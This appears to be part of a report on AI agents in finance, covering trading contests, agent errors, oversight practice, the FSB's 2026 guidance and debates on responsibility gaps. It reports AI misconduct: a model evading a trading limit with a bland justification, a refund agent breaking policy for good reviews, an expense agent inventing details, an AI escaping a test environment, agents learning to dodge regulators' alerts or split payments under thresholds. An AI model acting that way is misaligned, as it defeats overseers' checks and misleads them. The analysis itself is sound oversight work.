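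The losses are somewhat better evidence than the rankings. If each of the 32 results in the second round had been an independent coin toss, the chance of six or fewer profits would have been about one in 3,700. But the results were not independent, because the same eight models traded the same few stocks in the same two weeks. One bad week for technology shares could have caused most of the losses. Separate trials in different markets partly avoid this problem. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, compared 11 such contests and found that the median model made money in only two, according to ThinkAdvisor.

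General-purpose language models with simple tools appear to have mostly lost money after costs. This may not be true of a professional firm's agent. Moran expects the same agents to do better inside a hedge fund, with its private research and better execution. Many of the models are also now at least a generation old.

Losing money is not in itself rogue optimisation. The contests were not premature autonomy either, because the organisers staked small sums to find out what the models would do. A fund that handed its clients' savings to the same models because of a 17-day win would be a clear case of premature autonomy.

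What Nof1 observed about the models' behaviour may be more useful to a firm than the returns. When the instructions listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them as oldest to newest, even though the instructions stated the order. The delegation rule misses this kind of repeated error, and here models from different companies shared it. Nof1 also found that trivial changes in wording altered how the models traded. A firm that measures an agent's error rate at 0.5% and then edits the agent's instructions may no longer know the error rate.

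In one test, Nof1 barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model's internal reasoning contained objections to the limit. It then reset the count by issuing a new "trading plan" with a bland one-line justification, and went back to holding. The harm was trivial, but a reviewer who read only the justification would have seen nothing wrong.

### Mistakes by agents at work

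The most instructive report of a working agent's mistake is poorly documented. Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news outlet relaying the American broadcaster CNBC, reports that IBM found a customer-service agent approving refunds against company policy. Such refunds had brought the agent good reviews, and it began to optimise for reviews instead of following the policy. This is an almost pure case of rogue optimisation, because a manager who judged the agent by its reviews would have thought it was improving.

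The report does not name the company, give the amount refunded or explain how the agent learned from reviews. Most language models do not change through use, so the company may have stored the reviews where the agent could consult them, or retrained the agent on them. The case shows another weakness in the delegation rule, which treats the chance of error as fixed. Suppose the agent made improper refunds 0.5% of the time in testing, and each refund was worth $40. Under the rule, no refund would be reviewed. If the rate then rose to 30% over 100,000 requests, the company would lose $1.2m through small refunds that nobody reviewed.

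The same article describes a drinks maker whose AI system did not recognise new holiday labels on its cans. It treated the labels as a sign of a fault and kept ordering more production, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus cans. Each order may have looked unremarkable on its own. A cap on total daily production would have limited the damage, as a limit on total exposure would have at Knight.

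InvestmentNews' *AI is the future of financial services* (2025) reports an example from the Boston Consulting Group in which an agent managing expenses made up plausible transaction details when it received unclear input. Such details can lead directly to a payment or an entry in the accounts.

Hygentra's trading agents had a failure similar to Knight's. Naja and colleagues report that from 13 to 25 August 2026 a configuration flag disabled the part of the system that closed positions at preset losses or profits, while the agents could still open new ones. The paper is unusually open for a vendor's account of its own product, and it comes with trade records that outsiders can check.

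Cryptocurrency is a natural place to look for mistaken transfers because software can control a wallet without a bank's approval. HeadTopics' *GPT-5 และ Gemini พ่ายแพ้ในการแข่งขัน Alpha Arena ของ Nof1 บน Hyperliquid* mentions two losses, both caused by attacks. Someone tricked an agent called Freysa into handing over $47,000 in prize money, and in March 2025 a hacker got into the dashboard of another agent, AIXBT, and moved about $100,000 of ether. Both cases suggest that an agent's power to send money needs limits, but they are not evidence of how often agents send money to the wrong place by themselves.

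| Case | Failure | Known loss | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Rogue optimisation, helped by premature autonomy | Not given | Weak: second-hand, company unnamed |
| Drinks maker | Premature autonomy | Hundreds of thousands of surplus cans | Weak: second-hand, company unnamed |
| Expense agent | Hallucination | Not given | Weak: consultants' example, company unnamed |
| Hygentra's disabled safeguard | Premature autonomy | Mostly simulated trades | Moderate: company's own account, with trade records |
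| Freysa and AIXBT | Attacks, outside the four | $47,000 and about $100,000 | Weak: brief mentions in a news digest |

None of these cases is clearly an accountability gap, partly because the reports don't follow them far enough to show who paid.

### Which cases become public

The published cases show what can happen but not how often, partly because nobody counts the agents that worked. A firm that loses $20,000 through an agent's mistake also has little reason to announce it. Journalists prefer odd stories, so a factory that keeps filling cans when it should stop is more likely to make the news than an invoice paid twice.

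The statistics have the same problem. InvestmentNews repeats the Boston Consulting Group's figure that AI-related incidents rose by 21% from 2024 to 2025. Incidents per system would have fallen by about 40% if the number of AI systems in use doubled over that period, but risen by 10% if the number grew by 10%. More thorough reporting could also have produced the increase, even if the systems behaved no differently.

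Successes in trading also go unreported. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, writes in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that the results of public trading bots so far are "indistinguishable from random". But he expects anyone who finds a method that works to keep quiet and trade on it. Public contests may therefore understate how well the best private AI traders perform. Companies that sell trading agents, however, have an incentive to publish good results, and Naja and colleagues acknowledge that this concern applies to their own paper.

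It can also be unclear whether an AI agent or a person caused a reported loss. Naja and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that described themselves as AI. The audit found no clear evidence of autonomous action in many of the systems it sampled.

Nobody appears to have publicly and firmly traced a large loss at a regulated financial institution to an AI agent. Doing so would require records of what the agent did, evidence that the loss would not have happened without it, and preferably an outside investigator, as in the Knight case. An institution could record such a loss as an operational error or a bad trade without mentioning the agent.

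The absence of a case is still some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the risk is low, because very large losses are hard to hide. Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks, which the whole market could see. But if 300 institutions had each let agents control large sums for a year without such a loss, the yearly risk per institution could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. A 1% yearly chance of a loss the size of Knight's is an expected loss of $4.6m a year, which would pay for 920,000 reviews at $5 each.

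## What surveys and supervisors find about autonomy and oversight

The number of reviews a firm needs depends on how much authority it gives its AI systems. Surveys of financial firms give some idea of that authority, but most count firms that use AI agents, which is a poor guide to what the agents may do without approval.

### What the surveys count

In a worldwide survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of respondents from the financial sector reported active adoption of agents, according to a Reuters story in TechCentral (2026). This widely reported figure combines the 29% who were running pilots with the 23% who had gone further. A pilot might be a dozen employees using an agent to search the staff handbook. The law firm Burges Salmon describes very similar survey results in *An eye on AI in financial services*,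 with about 21% of firms past the pilot stage. It expects most of these to be financial technology companies whose products have enough rules built in to run well-defined, repetitive tasks.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. This implies that about 58% of financial firms have autonomous agents, more than twice the share that had got past a pilot in the Cambridge survey. The surveys came out within months of each other, so the gap probably reflects differences in who answered and how they understood the questions. For example, respondents could take "autonomy" to mean choosing which documents to read or which suppliers to pay.

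The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, looked at individual uses of AI as well as firms in their survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024) reports that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022, and that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, 24% of those uses, or about 13% of all uses, were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions alone but a person oversaw the critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous, and most AI was in functions that firms rated as having little impact.

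The 2% is a share of AI uses, not of decisions or money. If a bank has 50 uses of AI and the only autonomous one is a filter that blocks suspicious card payments, that filter may make more decisions in an hour than the other 49 make in a month. The figure also dates from 2024, when foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current agents, accounted for only 17% of uses. The Bank and the FCA repeat the survey every two years. JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* lists the next edition among the authorities' plans for 2026, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* confirms that work on it has begun.

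Some firms may not know about all the AI they use, so their survey answers may be wrong. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft guide for financial institutions, warns of "shadow AI", which employees use without permission or for purposes the firm has not approved. Vendors also add AI to products that a firm already owns. A compliance officer answering a survey will miss both unless the firm has looked for them.

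### From drafting to acting alone

The FSB draft includes case studies of unnamed firms, which help to show how much authority can vary:

| What the system may do | Example | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | An insurer's system prepares a preliminary assessment of a client in about 45 seconds | Underwriters review the draft |
| Propose an action | A bank's agent finds new fraud patterns and suggests rules to detect them | The fraud team approves each rule before the bank uses it |
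| Prepare a transaction | An agent fills in a payment but cannot reach the payment system | An employee sends the payment |
| Act within limits | A chatbot answers routine questions and hands over frustrated customers | Staff deal with the exceptions |
| Act without approval | A model approves or declines credit card applications | Staff monitor the results and hear appeals |

A more sophisticated AI system can easily have less authority than a simpler one. Most surveys would count a firm as a user of agents even if its agents only write drafts, but they might not count a lender whose credit model rejects thousands of applicants without human approval, because an ordinary predictive model is not an agent.

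An agent that can plan a payment still needs access to the payment system to make it, and a firm can let an agent read an account balance without letting it spend the money. A list of the agent's permissions is therefore better evidence of its authority than the vendor's description of it as autonomous. A good survey would ask firms how much money their systems could commit in an hour without approval, and how long they would take to stop those systems.

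The FSB found little evidence of firms using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) for fully autonomous trading, but reports that firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare trade instructions. Banks are more cautious about using AI in core financial decisions that affect customers than in operations and risk management. This suggests that the high adoption figures mostly describe systems near the top of the table, although it is a general judgement based on surveys and conversations with the industry, not a count.

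### Does human approval work?

Like Patel, the FSB stresses that reviewers need the ability and authority to intervene, and in its draft it adds that they need an incentive to do so. It lists as a common misconception the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output without thinking critically about it.

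This bias may get worse as systems improve. One bank in the draft uses an assistant that extracts figures for small-business loan applications with a little over 80% accuracy. The bank's credit officers presumably find mistakes often, which gives them a reason to keep looking. If a system is right 199 times in 200, its reviewer will find nothing wrong in almost every check and may start to skim.

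Suppose a new model cuts a firm's error rate from 2% to 0.5%, but the reviewers relax and their catch rate drops from 90% to 50%. The share of actions that go wrong and get past the reviewers changes from

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.20%

to

0.005 × 0.50 = 0.25%

The new model makes a quarter as many mistakes as the old one, but more mistakes reach customers because reviewers catch a smaller share of them. These catch rates are invented, and the real effect could be smaller. But a firm that assumes its reviewers will check the new model as carefully as they checked the old one may have too little protection against its mistakes.

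Reviewers also have an incentive to approve payments, because approval takes one click while a rejection requires them to explain the delay. Rewarding them for the number of payments they clear strengthens that incentive. The FSB suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions.

The draft also recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve whatever an agent proposes, which it calls rubber-stamping. But a careful reviewer of an accurate agent also approves nearly everything. If the agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, she rejects four payments in 1,000. Her manager would have to see about 750 approvals in a row to be 95% confident that she was catching less than 80% of the errors.

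Planting false payments among the real ones works much faster. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would miss two planted errors in a row only 4% of the time, so a manager who saw this would have good reason to worry. But the planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. A payment with an extra zero tests whether the reviewer reads the amount, but not whether she would notice that the payment leaves a subsidiary short of cash. The firm also has to make sure a planted payment cannot go out if she approves it.

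### Review at machine speed

Agents also take far more steps than one person can check. The FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake in any of them. If each step is 99.9% reliable and mistakes are independent, a 300-step task has only a 74% chance of being free of mistakes. An agent that completes 20 such tasks an hour takes 6,000 steps. At five seconds a step, checking them all would require more than eight people working without a break.

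A firm can instead review only the steps that have consequences outside the system. If each task ends in one payment, a single reviewer has 20 payments an hour to check and three minutes for each. This is feasible, but with each payment she is approving the result of 299 steps she has not seen. She therefore needs evidence that did not come from the agent. In the first section's example, the treasury agent's reviewer would have to see the bank's current credit limit, because the agent's summary would have repeated the old one.

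The FSB lists six common forms of oversight. The most demanding is "human-in-the-loop", in which a person approves every decision. In a looser form, people step in periodically or when something looks wrong. People can also limit what the system can do on its own, use AI tools to alert them to problems, switch the system off, or let customers appeal against its decisions. The right form depends partly on whether the firm can undo a mistake. An appeal may get a wrongly rejected applicant her loan, but it will not recover a payment that has gone to a criminal.

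A second AI system can work fast enough to monitor the first, but the two may make the same mistakes. If the agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong and the monitor independently catches 90% of these, one payment in 2,000 goes wrong unnoticed. If both systems read the same outdated document, the monitor may catch none of the resulting errors. A monitor is more useful if it draws on different information, such as the bank's own record of the account.

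*Agents of Change* (2026), a report by the British technology trade body techUK, documents agents in live use in fraud prevention, customer service, capital markets, insurance and payments. It lists human oversight at scale among the challenges that firms are still working on.

### What supervisors have looked at

Even a perfect reviewer of individual actions would miss some risks. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study by the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, examines the use of AI at each stage of trading. Like the economists' work on market crises, it warns that models which each behave sensibly can do harm together, and someone who approves one firm's trades sees only that firm's part.

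The study describes two extreme scenarios for the markets in ten years. In the good one, AI agents refuse manipulative orders, everyone receives information at the same time, and systems audit themselves and each other. In the bad one, agents discover that certain sequences of trades move prices profitably, and learn which patterns trigger regulators' alerts and which are easy to justify. The AFM considers neither extreme realistic.

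People play little part in day-to-day trading in either version. The two differ mainly in the agents' objectives, the quality of their data and the rules of the market, so keeping a person in the approval chain would not by itself produce the good outcome. The study still treats ongoing human oversight as essential for checking that models serve their intended purpose and do not act on distorted data.

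The AFM also says that trading firms remain fully accountable for what self-learning models do, and that authorities should set clear accountability standards before firms deploy trading agents at scale. It would supervise well-governed systems more predictably and proportionately, and examine opaque or high-risk ones more closely. This would give firms a reason to build systems that others can check, provided that supervisors can tell when a system's documentation makes it look better governed than it is.

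The study ranks risks by likelihood and impact, and describes its findings as a starting point for debate. It does not inspect firms or measure how often their controls fail. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) is closer to what firms actually do. It gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work, its contact with the industry, and programmes such as AI Live Testing. These examples can show firms what to copy or avoid, but they cannot establish what proportion of firms have adequate oversight.

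The same limit applies to the FSB's case studies, most of which describe successes. An exception is a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business. Tests showed that the new model did not consistently outperform the existing non-AI model, including on stability, and that its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed deployment and kept the old model, which is the opposite of premature autonomy. A survey of AI adoption would still count the bank as falling behind.

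### The FSB's guidance, from June to October 2026

The FSB published its draft on 10 June 2026. It offers 12 practices, from board duties to vendor management, as options rather than as an international standard. It says the amount of human oversight should depend on a use's materiality (how much it matters to the firm), risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. For agents that handle money, its suggestions include approval or dual authorisation above a set value, no direct access to payment systems, and a record of every transaction.

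More than 120 organisations and individuals responded, according to the FSB's list. Most were banks, trade associations and technology companies, but the list also includes Better Markets and Finance Watch, which campaign for the public interest in financial regulation. The final text appeared on 15 October. A Reuters report on CNA says the FSB strengthened its advice on agents because of the feedback, growing interest from financial firms, and the technology's distinct risks. The report also mentions policymakers' alarm after AI that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

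| | Draft, June | Final text, October |
|---|---|---|
| When an agent needs approval | For high-risk actions, steps outside its original scope, and transactions above a set value | When it meets clear triggers that the firm has set according to risk |
| Higher-risk uses | Oversight in proportion to risk | More intensive human oversight "will be critical" |
| How to regard agents | Adapt staff controls to treat them as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that they do not reason like humans |

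On approval, the final text differs from the draft only in emphasis, since the draft already tied oversight to risk. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the final text, says that firms should specify when approval is compulsory, based on the risks of each application. This is still better than relying mainly on monetary value. An agent that needs approval for payments above £50,000 could pay a £2m bill in 41 parts without approval, and an agent that earns rewards for speed might learn to do so. A firm can close this loophole by also requiring approval when the day's total passes a limit, when the recipient is new, or when the firm could not recall the payment.

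The triggers for a person to step in should depend on facts that the payment system can check however confident the agent is, such as whether an account number is new. The draft lists a low confidence score as one trigger, but that would not catch a confident hallucination.

Triggers for human review defeat their purpose if they select too many payments. If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day, the triggers select 1% of them, and each check takes three minutes, reviewers spend five hours a day on checks. If the triggers select 10%, the checks take 50 hours, and the firm must either hire more reviewers or accept rushed checks.

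Dropping the term "synthetic employees" matters because managers who think of an agent as a new recruit may assume that a successful trial period predicts later performance. An employee's past work is probably a good guide to their future work, but an agent's record may mean little once its vendor has replaced the underlying model, which the draft warns can happen without adequate notice. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final text as saying that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A cautious firm would therefore withdraw an agent's permission to act alone after any such change, until the agent had passed its tests again.

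The old comparison of agents to employees had some use. Firms already give employees individual logins, restrict what each can do, and prevent the person who requests a payment from approving it. These controls also make sense for agents, and the draft separately recommended individual identifiers and minimal permissions. A firm can apply such controls without expecting an agent to have an employee's judgement.

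### The industry's case

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other financial firms through trade associations in Europe, Asia and North America, was among the groups that objected to the phrase. In its response to the draft, GFMA (2026) argued that firms should focus on being able to trace what agents do, holding someone accountable and matching oversight to risk. It broadly supported the 12 practices but did not want supervisors to turn them from a menu of options into requirements. That concern is reasonable, since the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors even though they are not binding (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

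GFMA asked above all for proportionality. It argued that a low-risk internal tool needs less documentation and testing than a system that affects customers, and that automated alerts and independent tests may work better for such a tool than manual review. It wanted the FSB to judge oversight by whether it works rather than by whether a review step formally exists. The risk of rubber-stamping supports this view, because a firm that makes staff approve every meeting summary wastes their attention and may teach them to approve payments just as casually.

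The weak point is who decides that a use is low-risk. GFMA says firms are best placed to develop their own ways of assessing materiality, and they know their businesses better than a supervisor. But a firm saves money by choosing a low rating, and the refund and payment examples in the previous section show that small actions can add up to a large loss. Supervisors could let firms set their own ratings and then compare each rating with the most the system could lose before anyone stopped it.

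GFMA also argued that firms should use their existing controls for model risk, cyber security and vendors, and add new ones only where AI presents a new problem. This avoids duplication, and many of the necessary controls already exist. But the Knight Capital case showed that a limit on paper may not restrain the software, so a firm can rely on an existing control only if it has tested that control with the new system.

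The association itself says the old controls fall short in places. The suppliers of most financial firms' language models do not disclose their training data or full test results, so a bank cannot examine these models as it would its own. GFMA also says that approval before deployment is not enough for systems whose capabilities can change afterwards, and it asked the FSB to say more about continuous monitoring than the draft did. It warned that firms may lack the bargaining power to get better terms from AI suppliers, which makes advice to manage the risk by contract less realistic.

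Finally, GFMA welcomed the draft's recognition that not adopting AI also carries risks. The final text, as quoted by PYMNTS, lists reduced competitiveness and a weaker ability to detect and manage cyber threats. A bank that checks transactions by hand may well miss fraud that software would catch, and its customers bear some of the cost.

But this is an argument for using AI, not necessarily for letting it act alone. The FSB's best example of the benefits is the bank whose agent proposes fraud-detection rules. The agent helped create or update three-quarters of the bank's rules on card fraud, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. Other changes may have contributed. The bank got these results while its staff approved every new rule before it took effect. Approving a rule that will apply to millions of payments takes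 far less time than approving each payment.

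## The argument over whether anyone is responsible

When a person approves an AI agent's work, the firm has a record of who approved it. But that person may not be the one who should pay for a loss or take the blame. The phrase "accountability gap" covers five separate questions: who compensates the customer, which firm answers to the regulator, which individual the employer disciplines, whether the vendor shares the cost, and who deserves blame.

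### One loss and five answers

The CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion article for investment professionals, describes a portfolio that gradually becomes too concentrated although no single trade breaks a limit. In an invented version, a bank sells a savings plan to 30,000 customers and promises them a balanced mix of investments. An investment manager runs the plan for the bank using an AI agent from an outside vendor, and one of the manager's employees approves every trade, about 400 a day. Over five months the agent buys shares in chip makers, power companies and builders of data centres. It records them as three industries, but all three depend on spending on AI. When that spending disappoints, the plan loses £9m more than a balanced one would have, or £300 per customer.

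The answers would depend on the contracts and on local law, but they might be:

| Question | Possible answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who compensates the customers? | The bank, which then recovers the money from the manager | The bank promised a balanced plan |
| Which firm answers to the regulator? | The manager | It holds the licence to run the investments |
| Whom does the employer discipline? | The employee who approved the trades | Her name is in the log |
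| Does the vendor share the cost? | Yes, up to £500,000 | Its contract caps liability at a year's fees |
| Who deserves blame? | Disputed | Nobody saw the pattern forming |

The customers can get their money back even if nobody deserves blame. They might also get nothing even if everyone agrees that the manager was careless, because the bank and the manager have both gone bankrupt.

### The case for a gap

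The philosophical debate goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which argues that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they know about and control. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for what it does, because the manual lets her predict it. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this arrangement, because its behaviour comes to depend on what happens to it after it leaves the factory.

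In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and missing his meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it. Better programming could not have removed all such mistakes, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Supervision doesn't help if the machine is too fast for its supervisor or has better information. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, and so faces a responsibility gap that traditional ideas cannot close.

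The simulated traders that learned to collude fit this description well, because nobody told them to hold back their orders. Most language models fit it less well because they do not learn from use, but a vendor's update can change their behaviour just as unpredictably.

Matthias concedes that an operator may know how often a machine fails, but argues that such statistics do not help decide who is responsible because they do not guarantee against error. That may be right about blame for a particular error, but it seems wrong about compensation. A bank cannot predict which borrowers will default, but it expects some to and sets money aside. A firm whose agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong can do the same. Matthias himself mentions taxes and insurance as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

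Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias describes only one of at least four gaps. They call it the culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed because everyone involved has a good excuse. A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own actions, as when a fund manager cannot tell a client why the fund bought so many chip makers. A public accountability gap is a similar failure in government, where power moves from officials to programmers and contractors whom citizens cannot question. A financial supervisor that let a vendor's model choose which banks to inspect would risk creating this kind of gap.

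The fourth, the active responsibility gap, exists before anything goes wrong. People who build or use a system may not see preventing harm as their job, or may lack the skill or motivation to do it. In the savings example, the vendor's engineers may assume the manager checks for concentration, while the manager assumes the software does. This is probably the easiest gap for a firm to close, because the firm can make a named person responsible for the plan's total exposure and give her the means to limit it.

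Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations diluted blame long before AI, and that AI adds opacity and more people to the chain. They worry that people who can easily excuse themselves will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to be compensated.

The campaign group Better Markets describes why legal responsibility for an AI's behaviour can be hard to establish. Negligence depends on whether someone acted unreasonably and whether the harm was foreseeable, which is hard to determine if no engineer designed the behaviour. Other rules, including those against market manipulation in some legal systems, depend on intent. Better Markets cites a Bank of England warning that trading models might learn to profit from market stress and then act to cause it, without their managers knowing. Prosecutors could then find that a market was manipulated but that nobody intended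 it. Customers also have difficulty proving that a secret model caused their loss.

Better Markets nevertheless expects courts to hold the deploying firm liable whether or not anyone intended or foresaw the harm. It quotes the law professor Deborah DeMott, who argues that an AI system cannot legally be an "agent" because an agent must be able to take on duties. If software is only a tool, the firm that gave it authority is the obvious one to compensate the customer. But this would not establish the intent that some offences require.

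### The case against

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes writers who doubt that there is a responsibility gap from those who accept one but disagree about how much it matters. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap because he regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can include new technologies.

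A more practical reply to Matthias is that someone decided to use the system. The CFA Institute article argues that once an agent makes the trades, the important human decision is how to design the limits on what it may do and the conditions under which it must stop or ask. The people who choose and approve that design are accountable for it. Unpredictability is then a poor excuse, since a firm that cannot predict what an agent will do can give it less authority.

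In the savings example, a human manager chose to limit the size of each trade but not the plan's total exposure to AI spending. The article proposes that the firm approve such limits as formally as its investment policy, and that the investment committee regularly review how close the agent comes to them. It also warns of "governance drift", in which a firm widens limits to avoid interruptions and never narrows them again. Drift makes the human decision harder to identify. If five successive managers each raise a limit by 15%, the limit doubles without any of them deciding to double it.

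The deployment argument establishes who has to answer for a loss, but not that they did anything wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's comparison of AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper care. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody will be to blame for some AI accidents, provided the risk is as low as technology allows and no individual bears too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that it is sometimes acceptable for nobody to be to blame, but object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while lawyers are still arguing about what it means for AI. In finance, the strength of this objection depends on the task. A firm can count an invoice agent's errors within weeks, but may wait decades to learn whether an agent managed pensions well.

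Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. In his view, anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they were not at fault. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous of him to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. By the same reasoning, the manager's head of investments and the vendor's engineers would owe the savers an explanation. Unlike strict liability, this duty allows people to avoid blame by showing they took care.

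Kiener says his argument is not conclusive and that most philosophers do not recognise this kind of responsibility. The argument does explain why "the algorithm did it" is insulting as well as unhelpful. But a saver who has lost £300 would probably rather be compensated than receive many explanations, and Kiener's principle does not determine who should pay.

The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* suggests that the law can handle many of these mistakes but faces harder questions when people lose control of the systems they delegate to. One of its examples is the escape of OpenAI's systems during tests in July, but even there, people had decided to run the tests and chosen how to contain the systems. The deployment argument is weakest when nobody can find the person who made the decision. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent can keep operating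 after its owner dies, and that an owner can hide behind anonymous shell companies or a decentralised network. Whatever philosophers conclude about responsibility, a customer who loses money to such an agent has nobody to sue.

### The moral crumple zone

The public may blame someone long before anyone has worked out who was responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the nearest human operator of a complex automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator may take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation.

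Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the automatic system handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At one point the angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning. The warning then came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. The standards for certifying autopilots encouraged this focus, because an autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot enough time to take over.

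Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that they had received none, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the fault, and that months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer before the story came out. She expects crumple zones to form most readily just after a highly publicised accident. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents, mostly as the American press covered them, so it does not show how common the pattern is. She writes about public perceptions of blame, which may differ from legal liability.

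The employee who approves 400 trades in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Her screen shows the trade but not the plan's total exposure to AI spending, so she could not have seen the problem. Disciplining her would be unfair, even though her name is on every trade. Her position resembles that of the Therac-25 technicians. Because the loss built up over months, investigators might well take the time to find the missing limit.

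If a concentration warning had instead appeared on 60 trades a day, and she had dismissed it each time because her manager had told her it was usually false, she would look much more like the Air France pilots. A headline saying that she ignored thousands of warnings would be true. Firms have a bad incentive to use warnings rather than limits that block the trade, because a warning costs less and moves the blame to whoever clicks past it.

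Some reviewers deserve blame. If the employee approved the trade without looking at the exposure figure, even though it was in front of her and she had time to read it and authority to stop the trade, she was careless. A firm could check by giving the same trades to five of her colleagues under the same conditions. If most of them also approve the trades, the fault is probably in the process.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

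Economists usually care less about who deserves blame for a loss than about who will prevent the next one. Their standard advice is to charge losses to the party that can prevent them most cheaply.

Suppose the £9m loss has a 2% chance of happening in any year, making the expected loss £180,000 a year. For £20,000 a year, the manager can install a block that limits the plan's total exposure to any one source of risk. The block cuts the chance to 0.4%, saving an average of £144,000 a year. If each of the 30,000 customers instead spent £10 worth of time checking the plan, that would cost £300,000. Liability should therefore fall on the manager. For a fault in the agent itself, such as reading a list of prices backwards, liability should probably fall on the vendor, because one repair would protect all of the vendor's clients.

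A manager that expected to pay for the whole loss would install the block. But a manager that owns only £500,000 can lose no more than that, so the block saves it an average of £8,000 a year. It would do better to keep the £20,000 and risk going bankrupt about once in fifty years. A vendor whose contract caps its liability at £500,000 has just as little reason to spend £20,000 on a precaution.

Liability also fails if nobody can show what caused the loss. If customers can prove their case only one time in ten, the block saves even a rich manager £14,400 a year, which is less than the block costs. The manager then has a reason to keep poor records. A court or regulator could reverse that incentive by presuming that the agent caused the loss unless the firm's records show otherwise.

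Better Markets points to joint liability, under which every company in a product's supply chain is responsible for the harm. It expects this to make each company watch its own risks more carefully. Joint liability helps customers, who would not have to work out which company was at fault. But splitting the cost of a loss can weaken each company's incentive to prevent it. If ten companies expect to pay equal shares, the block saves each only £14,400 a year, so none would buy it alone.

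### Negligence, strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for any loss its agent causes, however careful it was. Compulsory insurance can support either rule, by making sure that the money is there. The table pairs it with strict liability:

| | Negligence | Strict liability | Strict liability with compulsory insurance |
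|---|---|---|---|
| What customers must prove | Carelessness, and that it caused the loss | That the agent caused the loss | That the agent caused the loss |
| If the firm was careful | Customers bear the loss | The firm pays | The insurer pays |
| If the firm cannot pay | Customers bear the loss | Customers bear the loss | The insurer pays, up to the policy limit |

Negligence law works well when a court can tell what a careful firm would have done. If the court would expect a block on total exposure, the manager will install one. But many uses of agents have no accepted standard of care yet, and it is hard to show that a firm should have foreseen behaviour that surprised everyone.

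A negligence rule can also encourage firms to use agents too much. Even with the block, the expected loss is £36,000 a year, and under negligence the customers bear it. Suppose the agent is worth £40,000 a year more to the manager than its old method. After paying for the block, the manager is £20,000 better off, so it uses the agent even though customers lose more than the manager gains. Under strict liability, the manager would also have to cover the £36,000, so it would keep the old method.

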